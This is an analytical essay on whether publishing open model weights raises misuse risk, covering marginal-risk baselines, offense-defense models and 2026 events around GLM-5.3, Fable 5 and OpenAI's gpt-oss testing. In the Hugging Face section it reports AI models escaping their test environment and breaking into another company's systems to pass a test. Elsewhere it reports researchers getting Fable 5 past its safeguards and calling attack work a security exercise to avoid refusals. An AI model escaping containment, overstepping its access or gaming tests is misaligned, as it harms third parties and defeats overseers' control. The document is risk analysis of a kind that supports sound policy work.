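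But states can save this labour without published weights. The Chinese group used Claude to do this work until Anthropic banned its accounts. A private copy of an open model would have avoided that risk, but open models were further behind closed ones in 2025 than they are now, which may be one reason the group used Claude. Some states can also turn to their own country's AI companies. The Chinese developers of leading open models offer them as hosted services too, so a Chinese agency could probably use these models even if their weights stayed private. The British and American governments have tested closed American models without system-level safeguards, which is more access than the public has.

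The claim that rich states gain little from published weights is therefore most convincing for states that can get a comparable model from companies in their own country or an ally's. It does not depend on their agencies having secretly built something better. The claim would be weaker if a company published a model better than any a rival state could otherwise get, because even a rich rival might then gain a good deal.

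### Companies at the frontier

Private companies built every leading model in the tests above, so the claim that states set the frontier, taken literally, is wrong for the models that outsiders can measure. In Epoch AI's index of general capability for May 2026, models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic scored highest, and the best open models came from Chinese companies.

Such a company can build a highly capable model, as Z.ai has. According to CAISI, researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, though it could also spend investors' money. About five months after the listing, it published GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model at the time.

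Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, so only a government with access to a large share of the world's AI hardware could plausibly have a secret model that beats all of these. Public tests could not rule out such a model. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Companies control much of this hardware. Almost every other state has to get a frontier model from a company, by paying for access, stealing the weights or downloading them.

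A company's decision to release weights matters more if its models are ahead of those that states have. A government agency with a better model of its own would learn little from the published weights. If the company is at the frontier, publishing could give states and everyone else a capability they lacked.

### Poorer states and proxies

Poorer states, and the armed groups and hackers who act as proxies for other governments, may gain much more than rich states do. By Epoch's figures, countries other than the United States and China together account for about 18% of the computing power added since 2022, and some of them have very little. Few of them could train a model close to the frontier, but running one is much easier. A small state's security service could probably afford the 64 chips Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, or the eight that can run GLM-5.2, even if most individuals could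 not.

Such a service also has staff who can adapt a model and use it for months. It may therefore get the most uplift, because it has enough resources to use a strong model fully but not enough to build one. Suppose three poorer states could carry out the attack in the invented example 30% of the time without the model and 60% of the time with it. Together they would add 0.9 successes, 30 times as many as the three rich states. A single tier for "states" would hide this difference. RAND's scale separates most state operations from the few at the top, but it would rank the rich states higher even though they gain less.

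Some evidence suggests that poorer governments would use these models. The consultant in Mali whose mass-surveillance system now runs on local models was working for the state intelligence service. As that system shows, a government can also do harm without breaking into anything abroad. A government that already has its citizens' telephone records may lack only the analysts to search them, and a model can do part of the analysts' work.

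Anthropic likewise concluded from the espionage campaign that groups with less experience and money could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind, because the operation relied mainly on ordinary tools and a commercial model. This is a forecast, and the group behind the campaign was well resourced. It had to choose its targets, build software to coordinate several copies of Claude, and check unreliable results. A poorer service might manage this on a smaller scale, especially against local businesses, journalists or opposition parties with weak security.

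A government that gives a proxy its own hacking tools risks losing them, because victims can study the tools and trace them back. Giving the proxy a model that anyone can download carries less of that risk. The government could also adapt the model first, so that a group with few skills of its own would benefit from the work of a state's experts. Anyone who judged the group by its staff and budget would still consider it a low-tier attacker.

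## Marginal risk: comparing a release with what is already available

The invented example of novices, specialists and states compared attackers who had the model with attackers who had nothing in its place. A real attacker who cannot get one model will use something else, such as a search engine, an older open model or a closed model that sometimes refuses to help. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what these alternatives already make possible:

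marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

The harm expected without the release includes all the harm attackers can do with other tools. If a similar model is already available, this may nearly equal the harm expected with the release, and a developer that considers only what people could do with its own model will overestimate the danger of the release.

### Definitions from 2024

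Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They proposed a six-step analysis. The analyst (1) identifies the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources, (2) describes the risk that exists without open models, (3) describes the defences that exist without them, (4) presents evidence that open models add to the risk, (5) judges how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and (6) states the uncertainties and assumptions.

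By this standard, six of the seven earlier studies they examined were incomplete. They thought none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though they did not call the studies wrong. They also applied the steps to two threats. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. The marginal risk they found from fake sexual images of real people was considerable, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and the models needed so little computing power that nobody could realistically stop them from spreading.

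An estimate of marginal risk depends on the tools and defences available when it is made. The judgement about software flaws was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By September 2026, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, so a developer could no longer rely on that judgement.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) set a stricter test with three conditions. The risk must be greater when the weights are public than when they are closed, and greater for large general-purpose models than for smaller models or other technology. For any policy that would restrict weights, future open models must also add risk beyond that from models already published. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be appropriate. It also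 saw that this evidence is hard to collect, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. They may be able to prove only after a release that the model should have stayed closed.

### Marginal risk and capability-only planning

Capability-only planning and marginal-risk analysis can lead to opposite conclusions about releasing the same model. Suppose a new model could guide a science graduate through most of the work of making a known pathogen, and a model that anyone can already download could do the same. A planner who considers only what attackers could do with the new model will want to keep it closed, while an analyst who compares it with the available model will find that publishing it adds almost no risk.

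Analyses of marginal risk often leave out attackers' intentions too. Many evaluators compare test scores, which measure marginal capability rather than marginal risk. To estimate the difference in expected harm, they would also need to know how many people would misuse the added capability.

The missing estimate of how many people are hostile does not matter if a release gives nobody any new ability, because the release then adds no harm. But scoring the same as an available model is not enough to establish this. A model that matched Kimi K3 but ran on one chip instead of 64 would make the same ability available to many more people.

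### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI combined the two approaches in August 2025, before publishing gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, first estimated the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, then compared the result with those of other models.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not have built it. Judged by budget alone, this attacker would rank above RAND's third tier. The researchers acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to produce versions of gpt-oss that did not refuse requests and were as good as possible at biology or hacking. They kept these versions private.

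One biology test, which asked open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows why the researchers also tested a retrained version of the model. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the researchers' approximate human-expert baseline of 20%.

On the four main biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one and lower on the other three. It generally beat the other open models, but often only slightly. On most tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before retraining. The difference was clearer on a new test of correcting laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss beat the other open models even before retraining. In a separate set of tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the retrained model performed about as well as o3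 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access.

Retraining helped less with hacking. The model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error, and no version did better than o3. Every model failed completely on five simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws might manage that many attempts in private, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

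Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They gave more weight to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing technology, than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little about an open model after publication. This irreversibility is more often used to argue for looking only at capability.

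The study is good evidence that a developer can make both comparisons, but OpenAI did not have to choose between them because both favoured release. The retrained gpt-oss generally scored below o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classed as "High" capability. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The retrained model also added little to what other models offered. The comparisons would have conflicted if gpt-oss and another open model had both reached the High level. The study did not estimate how many people would try to misuse gpt-oss.

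### Choosing the baseline

The marginal risk of a release depends on what an analyst compares it with. Suppose a certain attacker would succeed 12% of the time with a new open model. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| What the attacker would otherwise use | Chance of success | Change from publishing the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | +10 points |
| Closed model with safeguards | 4% | +8 points |
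| Best existing open model | 10% | +2 points |
| Closed model without safeguards | 14% | −2 points |

The most useful baseline is the best alternative the attacker could get, which here is the existing open model. Comparing the release with web search made more sense in 2024, when NTIA could write that no model gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Now that capable open models can be downloaded, that comparison would overstate the risk added by the new release, because it would include abilities that earlier releases had already made public.

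The figure in the last row is negative because a closed model without safeguards would help this attacker more than the new open model. Most attackers cannot get such a model, so it is a poor baseline for them. OpenAI nevertheless used a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests as its closed baseline in biology. It was meant as an upper limit on what someone might get from the public version by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. That is reasonable if these methods usually work, but if they usually fail, the comparison understates how much the open model adds, because the attacker can get that help only from the open model.

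Some developers' safeguards work much better than others'. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, notes that one DeepSeek model never refused CAISI's requests for help with hacking or internet fraud, while similar American models almost always refused. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed service is safe. As companies improve their safeguards, closed models become less useful to attackers, so an equally capable open release adds more risk relative to them.

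The best available alternative also depends on the attacker. An expert who can get past a closed model's safeguards may gain nothing from a slightly worse open model, whereas a novice who cannot get past them may gain a lot. Zhang therefore argues that evaluators must state which attackers they have in mind before anyone can compare their results. Suppose one laboratory finds that biologists succeed 40% of the time with an old model, and another finds that novices succeed 15% of the time with a new one. The new model may still be more dangerous despite the lower success rate. If the same novices would have succeeded only 5% of the time with the old model, the new one has tripled their chances.

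In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI retrained its own model as a well-funded attacker might, but lacked the capacity to do the same with the other open models. The comparison therefore probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, which strengthens the finding that it added little. A rival developer could not use its own model's scores from the study to show that the model was harmless, because that model had not been retrained in the same way.

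According to Zhang, the International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of more than 100 independent experts, warns that shared baselines are often difficult to establish and that comparisons without them can mislead. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. Because a comparison on the day of release cannot settle how much harm will follow, they want developers to specify in advance which developments would require them to repeat the comparison.

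### Small additions over many releases

A developer that compares each model with the best one already published can approve every release while the total risk keeps rising. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5%, the risk ends up at

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

times its original level, an increase of 63%. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 10% would have passed all ten. The rule fails to notice the rise because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

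Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could raise the frontier to dangerous levels without any single clear jump. AISI's tests suggest that something similar has happened in hacking, where open models improved a great deal between July and December without closing the gap with closed ones. They had added little compared with the closed frontier, but a great deal compared with what attackers could download in June.

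The 63% figure assumes that defences do not improve. If better defences cut the risk by 5% after each release, the risk would end slightly below where it began, because 1.05 × 0.95 is just under 1. The increases in risk may also overlap, since ten models that all help with the same step of an attack could add much less than ten that each help with a different step.

One remedy is to measure every release against a fixed baseline, such as the models available on a certain date. Another is to set an absolute limit on what any open model may do. Both would catch a gradual rise in risk, but neither could reverse it. The tenth release in the example adds about 7.8% of the original risk. Blocking it would leave the risk 55% higher than at the start, because the first nine models would still be in circulation. Each of the ten developers could truthfully say that withholding their own model would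 make little difference.

An absolute limit brings back part of capability-only planning, because it depends on what people could do with a model regardless of what else is available. The developer can still consider who would use that ability. Setting a limit on expected harm requires an estimate of people's intentions, and setting a limit on test scores also involves one implicitly, because somebody has to decide which scores are worrying enough.

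### The argument that someone else will release anyway

Developers can also compare a release with models that do not exist yet. Some argue that if a competitor is about to publish a similar model, withholding weights gives up the benefits of release without preventing any harm.

This argument is partly right, but it depends on timing. Suppose a model would add one unit of harm a month until something equivalent was public. If a competitor is certain to publish an equivalent in five months, releasing now adds 5 units. That is much less than the total harm people may do with the model over its lifetime, but it is more than zero. If there is also a 25% chance that nobody will publish an equivalent for two years, the expected addition over those two years is

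0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 24 = 9.75 units.

Six of those units come from the less likely case, so it is not enough to say that someone else will probably release a similar model. The developer needs to estimate how soon that will happen and what happens if that estimate is wrong. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by a few months, which is a starting point for estimating the timing in that field only.

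Delaying a model's wider release can be useful even if attackers get a similar model a few months later. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders about five months before GLM-5.3 gave attackers a similar ability. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in that time, although they were describing their own company's programme, and finding a vulnerability is only the first step towards fixing it.

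Competitors' decisions can also change. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts think China, home of the leading open developers, may soon tighten its rules. If it does, an American company that published a dangerous model because it expected a Chinese competitor to publish one could turn out to be wrong.

The marginal-risk argument can also be self-fulfilling. Two developers might have equivalent models that would cause 12 units of harm in total if either or both became public. Each expects the other to publish, so each calculates that its own release adds nothing. Both then publish, causing 12 units of harm that neither calculation included. NTIA guards against this conclusion by saying that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more.

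Publishing a model with better safeguards than a competitor's would not remove the competitor's model from circulation, and attackers would choose whichever served them better. This weakens the case some developers might make that publishing their own model first would be the lesser evil.

### The order of June 2026

Events in June 2026 seemed to illustrate the argument. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted defenders. Both were closed and used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model in the United States or abroad (Khawam describes the terms as an export control directive). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched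 off both models for everyone.

Z.ai then offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June under a licence with few restrictions (Lambert, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, 2026). Anyone could therefore obtain a Chinese company's model when an American company could not let foreigners use its own through a monitored service. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported the praise for GLM-5.2 while Washington was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

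However, the Chinese model was not a full replacement. 赵's *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”* reports that it scored 74.4 on one programming test, against 75.1 for Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. On a harder test, it scored 13 against 26. CAISI found it only as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, did not appear until November. Z.ai's founder had predicted in June that open models would have Fable's abilities before the first quarter of 2027.

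The timing is also weak evidence that restricting one company causes another to release, because Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order. Lambert thinks Z.ai chose the unusual Saturday launch to exploit criticism of Anthropic. That motive might have affected the date, but it could hardly have led Z.ai to develop the model.

Anthropic's defence was an argument about marginal risk. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model the company tried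 could reproduce the demonstration.

If those tests were sound, the reported technique added almost no risk, because attackers had easier ways to get the same help. But the tests do not show that the underlying model added no risk. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and relied on safeguards to keep that ability from the public. Publishing the weights would have removed that protection, so Anthropic's argument for restoring Fable 5 could not have justified an open release of the same model.

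The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to 赵's account of a Bloomberg report, the legal ground for the controls was an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, so officials were considering who might use the ability as well as how powerful it was.

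### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers can each release a model with the same dangerous ability, the one least worried about the danger decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Even if all the developers want to do good and are equally careful, a large enough group is likely to include one that underestimates the danger.

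Suppose five developers have equivalent models that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

If ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 89%. With five developers, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 4.4% to bring the chance that at least one errs down to 20%.

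The same arrangement protects against excessive caution. If release would do more good than harm and each of the five developers had a 20% chance of wrongly withholding, the chance that all five withheld would be 0.032%. Having many independent developers therefore makes release more likely, whether or not it is a good idea. Shared methods weaken the effect. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance of a wrong release would stay at 20%.

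A developer that is about to release first should ask why the others have held back, even though the 67% chance from the curse seems to support the claim that someone else will release anyway. Suppose the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone tested it, and each of five developers judges correctly 80% of the time. A developer that knows only its own favourable result should put the chance that the model is safe at 80%. If it learns that the other four independently judged the model dangerous, that chance falls to about 1.5%.

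Competitors' decisions not to release their weights are much weaker evidence than this, because a company that sells access to its models has a commercial reason to withhold even a harmless one. The developer needs to see the competitors' test results, or at least learn whether they withheld the weights for fear of misuse.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that those involved can reduce the problem by pooling their evidence before anyone acts, allowing for the likelihood that whoever acts first is too optimistic, or leaving the decision to the group or a shared authority. An authority can decide only for the developers it governs. The June order bound Anthropic but not Z.ai, which published its weights four days later.

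## What defenders lose when weights are withheld

Attacker tiers leave out the defenders who can also use published weights, such as hospital security teams, volunteers who maintain free software, and firms that companies hire after a break-in. A developer who relies on the tiers therefore never counts what these defenders gain from a release or lose when the weights are withheld.

Defenders' gains from a release could outweigh the harm. In the invented example of 1,000 novices, 20 specialists and three states, publishing the model raised the expected number of successful attacks from 7.7 to about 18.7. If defenders used the same model to stop 59% of those attacks, the total would fall back to 7.7. If they stopped more, the release would reduce successful attacks even though it made attackers in every tier more capable. The tiers don't help judge whether defenders could stop that many.

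Military planners also assessed their own forces. Kehm's commander tested each of his options against the enemy's capabilities, so he had to know what his own forces could do. A developer who uses attacker tiers without assessing defenders in the same way is using only half of this method.

### When wider access favours defence

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when both sides in a conflict invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws, more investment by both sides favours the attacker when both have invested little, and the defender once both have invested a lot. An AI model that makes everyone better at finding software flaws acts much like extra investment by both sides.

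A simplified calculation shows why the advantage changes hands. Suppose that a program has five flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, each with the same chance *p* of finding any one flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is

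1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^5.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (*p*) | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 76.3% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 4.9% |

With poor tools, neither side finds much. With moderately good tools, the attacker often finds something the defender missed, and with excellent tools the defender misses almost nothing. A model that raised both sides' chance of finding a flaw from 10% to 50% would double the attacker's chance of finding one the defender missed, while a model that raised both from 50% to 90% would halve it. The effect of publishing the weights therefore depends heavily on how good the existing tools are at the time.

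The calculation also assumes that every fix arrives in time. If each fix had only a 50% chance of reaching a given computer before the attack, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw in that computer would rise from 90.5% when *p* is 50% to 96.9% when *p* is 99%. Better tools would then keep helping the attacker, no matter how good they became.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, made a similar point about publishing research. Publication helps attackers more if they could not have found the knowledge themselves and can easily apply it, and helps defenders more if an effective countermeasure exists and they can spread it. Disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, because one patch can protect every user and an attacker might have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their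 conclusions about openness from computer security without checking that disclosure also favours defenders in AI.

Disclosing a flaw shows maintainers exactly what to fix, whereas publishing weights gives them a tool that may find thousands of flaws. Somebody still has to run the tool, check its results and write the patches, while attackers need only one exploitable flaw.

### Patches and medical countermeasures

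Software favors defenders more than most fields do, but patching is slower and less reliable than the theory suggests. In September, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had begun using a flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, within a day of its disclosure. The flaw let them read files on a server without logging in.

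In October, GitLab fixed another flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026), it affected 12 years of releases that customers run on their own servers, and each of those customers had to upgrade. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the Alpine Linux project found that upgrading GitLab alone had left the flaw open in Ruby, the programming language that GitLab runs on. The project rebuilt its server after someone tried to exploit the flaw.

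Defenders are much worse off in biology. After an outbreak starts, scientists have to identify the pathogen, then develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and get it to people. Even the exceptionally fast development of the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. AI can shorten the design stage, but trials and manufacturing take much of the time. In the calculation, almost no fix arrives before the attack, so a model that makes attackers and defenders equally capable mainly helps attackers.

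Some defences against biological attack, such as stockpiled drugs, better ventilation and the screening of DNA orders, can be in place beforehand. They depend mostly on money and regulation, and governments can pay for them whether or not a developer publishes its weights. The objection that withholding weights hurts defenders therefore applies mainly to software.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

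In July 2026, Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, investigated an attack on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the site's data-processing machines. From there it gained deeper access, collected several of the company's credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. It also reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had tampered with its public models and datasets.

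The intruder was an autonomous AI agent system that carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face detected it with an alarm system that uses language models to separate real threats from everyday noise. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

The company's staff first tried leading closed models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual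 days, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

GLM-5.2 was useful here partly because its safeguards are permissive. CAISI had found that they allow the model to help develop working attacks, which evaluators had counted against it, but a model that permits this is also less likely to reject a log full of attack code.

When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the intruder. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own. Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The two models found a flaw in their test environment, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass the test.

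Keeping the weights closed therefore did not prevent the attack. Because no hostile person was involved, even a perfect estimate of how often people intend harm would not have helped predict it. A planner who considered only what the models could do would have been better prepared.

Sherman concludes that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that refused to help. That conclusion is fair, but Sherman also says the company used GLM-5.2 to detect the breach. Hugging Face reports using GLM-5.2 only for the analysis afterwards and does not name the model that triggered its alarm.

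The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block legitimate defence and that an open model can fill the gap. It does not show how often this happens, because companies that get the help they need from a hosted model have little to announce. The only measured benefit was the time saved in the investigation. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, and that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its disclosure is more restrained than Delangue's claim and describes the experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

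The benefit of a release, like its risk, needs a baseline. GLM-5.2 was already public in July, so a developer deciding whether to publish a newer model could count in favour of release only what that model would have added to Hugging Face's gain.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), all the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* adds that this training included practice at finding security flaws in controlled environments.

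Z.ai published scores on three hacking tests. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws, and the other two measure how well it turns flaws into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 | not given |

On these figures, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws, the task that helps defenders most, but was well behind them at building attacks. It had still improved quickly at attacks, scoring more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai had set out to make the model better at discovering flaws and had not intended so large a gain in exploiting them. The gain came about because training rewarded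 the model for exploiting vulnerabilities. Training a model for defence may therefore improve its ability to attack more than the developer intended.

Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. It rated over 1,000 of the vulnerabilities high or critical. The ledger is the best evidence of what the models had done for defenders, although it counts discoveries rather than repairs. Each project had an average of about nine flaws to deal with, and volunteers maintain many open-source projects.

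Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use its model's most sensitive features. It withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models and have set no date to end this requirement.

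The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai defended publishing the weights by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few developers of closed models should not control them. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. According to the *Wired* article *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), the model could help companies that wanted a cheaper way to find hidden bugs, but could be a problem if criminals used it. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

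The weights came out about two weeks after the announcement. That is long enough to protect people whose software updates itself every week, as Firefox and Chrome now do, but far too short for a company that runs an old copy of GitLab and upgrades it once a year.

### Warnings, tests and the October disclosures

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with this level of skill would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In an assessment published a month later, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they granted that defenders could benefit from it too. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with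 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April.

In Epoch AI's experiments, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published security fixes into attacks. Ament and colleagues explain that the model built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers behaved as an attacker would, except that they called the work a security exercise, and none of the services they used to access the model refused to help.

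The $1,000 cost of each attack excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including a realistic test environment, and about as much on Chrome without success. To get past the protections in the latest versions of Firefox, the model needed an additional, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it on 27 October. The same model and experiment thus produced both an attack and a defence, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

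By then the security industry was dealing with what some people called "Black October". Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) listed eight serious incidents that came to light in about a week, including one in which somebody posted Linux vulnerabilities to the wrong group chat. The most prominent incident was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the flaws had a severity score of 9.2 and that a leak forced the maintainers to schedule emergency fixes.

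These events came soon after the release of GLM-5.3, but the evidence linking them to open models varies a great deal.

| Event in 2026 | What connects it to an open model |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | Closed models attacked; an open model helped with the investigation |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, August | Researchers found open-source AI agents, but agent software can run on open or closed models |
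| Attacks on six Firefox versions, September and October | GLM-5.3 built them, but only in Epoch's tests |
| First GitLab flaw, September | Attackers used it, with no established link to an open model |
| PHP2Shell and the second GitLab flaw, October | No established link |

A wave of disclosures is also ambiguous evidence of harm. Flaws must be found and reported before their makers can fix them, so a rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are using AI successfully. In the simplified calculation, progress towards the bottom of the table would appear as such a rise. The rise is dangerous in the meantime, because each disclosure gives attackers a clue and a few days or weeks to use it.

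Later evidence again comes from tests. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported on 9 November that Japan's AI Safety Institute had found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. This result makes the danger more plausible but does not show that an open model was used in a real attack.

### Whether an early open release would have been "fine"

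In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He thought there would have been more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. He based this on GLM-5.3, which had crossed the same capability threshold. More than a month later, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert thought that people who predicted unprecedented harm from open models had made a falsifiable prediction and would turn out to be wrong.

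That is a reasonable way to test a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* defends a similar approach, arguing that people can watch damage from criminal hacking as it happens and respond, whereas an AI system planning to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready. But if the outcome is bad, people can only fix software and hold back the next model.

The evidence from GLM-5.3 also supports a weaker conclusion about April than the one Lambert drew. When Z.ai published the model's weights in late August, selected defenders had already spent several months using Mythos Preview to find flaws, work they had not begun in April. If that work partly explains the quiet weeks after the release, those weeks are evidence that the defenders' head start helped, and an open release in April would have removed it. A month is also a short time in which to look for attacks,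 because the most skilled intruders try to remain undetected for much longer. Someone who attacks with a private copy of a model leaves no record with any provider, so a lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that there were none.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also gave more credit to people in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability without predicting a disaster. An earlier Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, had already acknowledged that hacking was a more tangible danger than the ones people had feared from previous open models.

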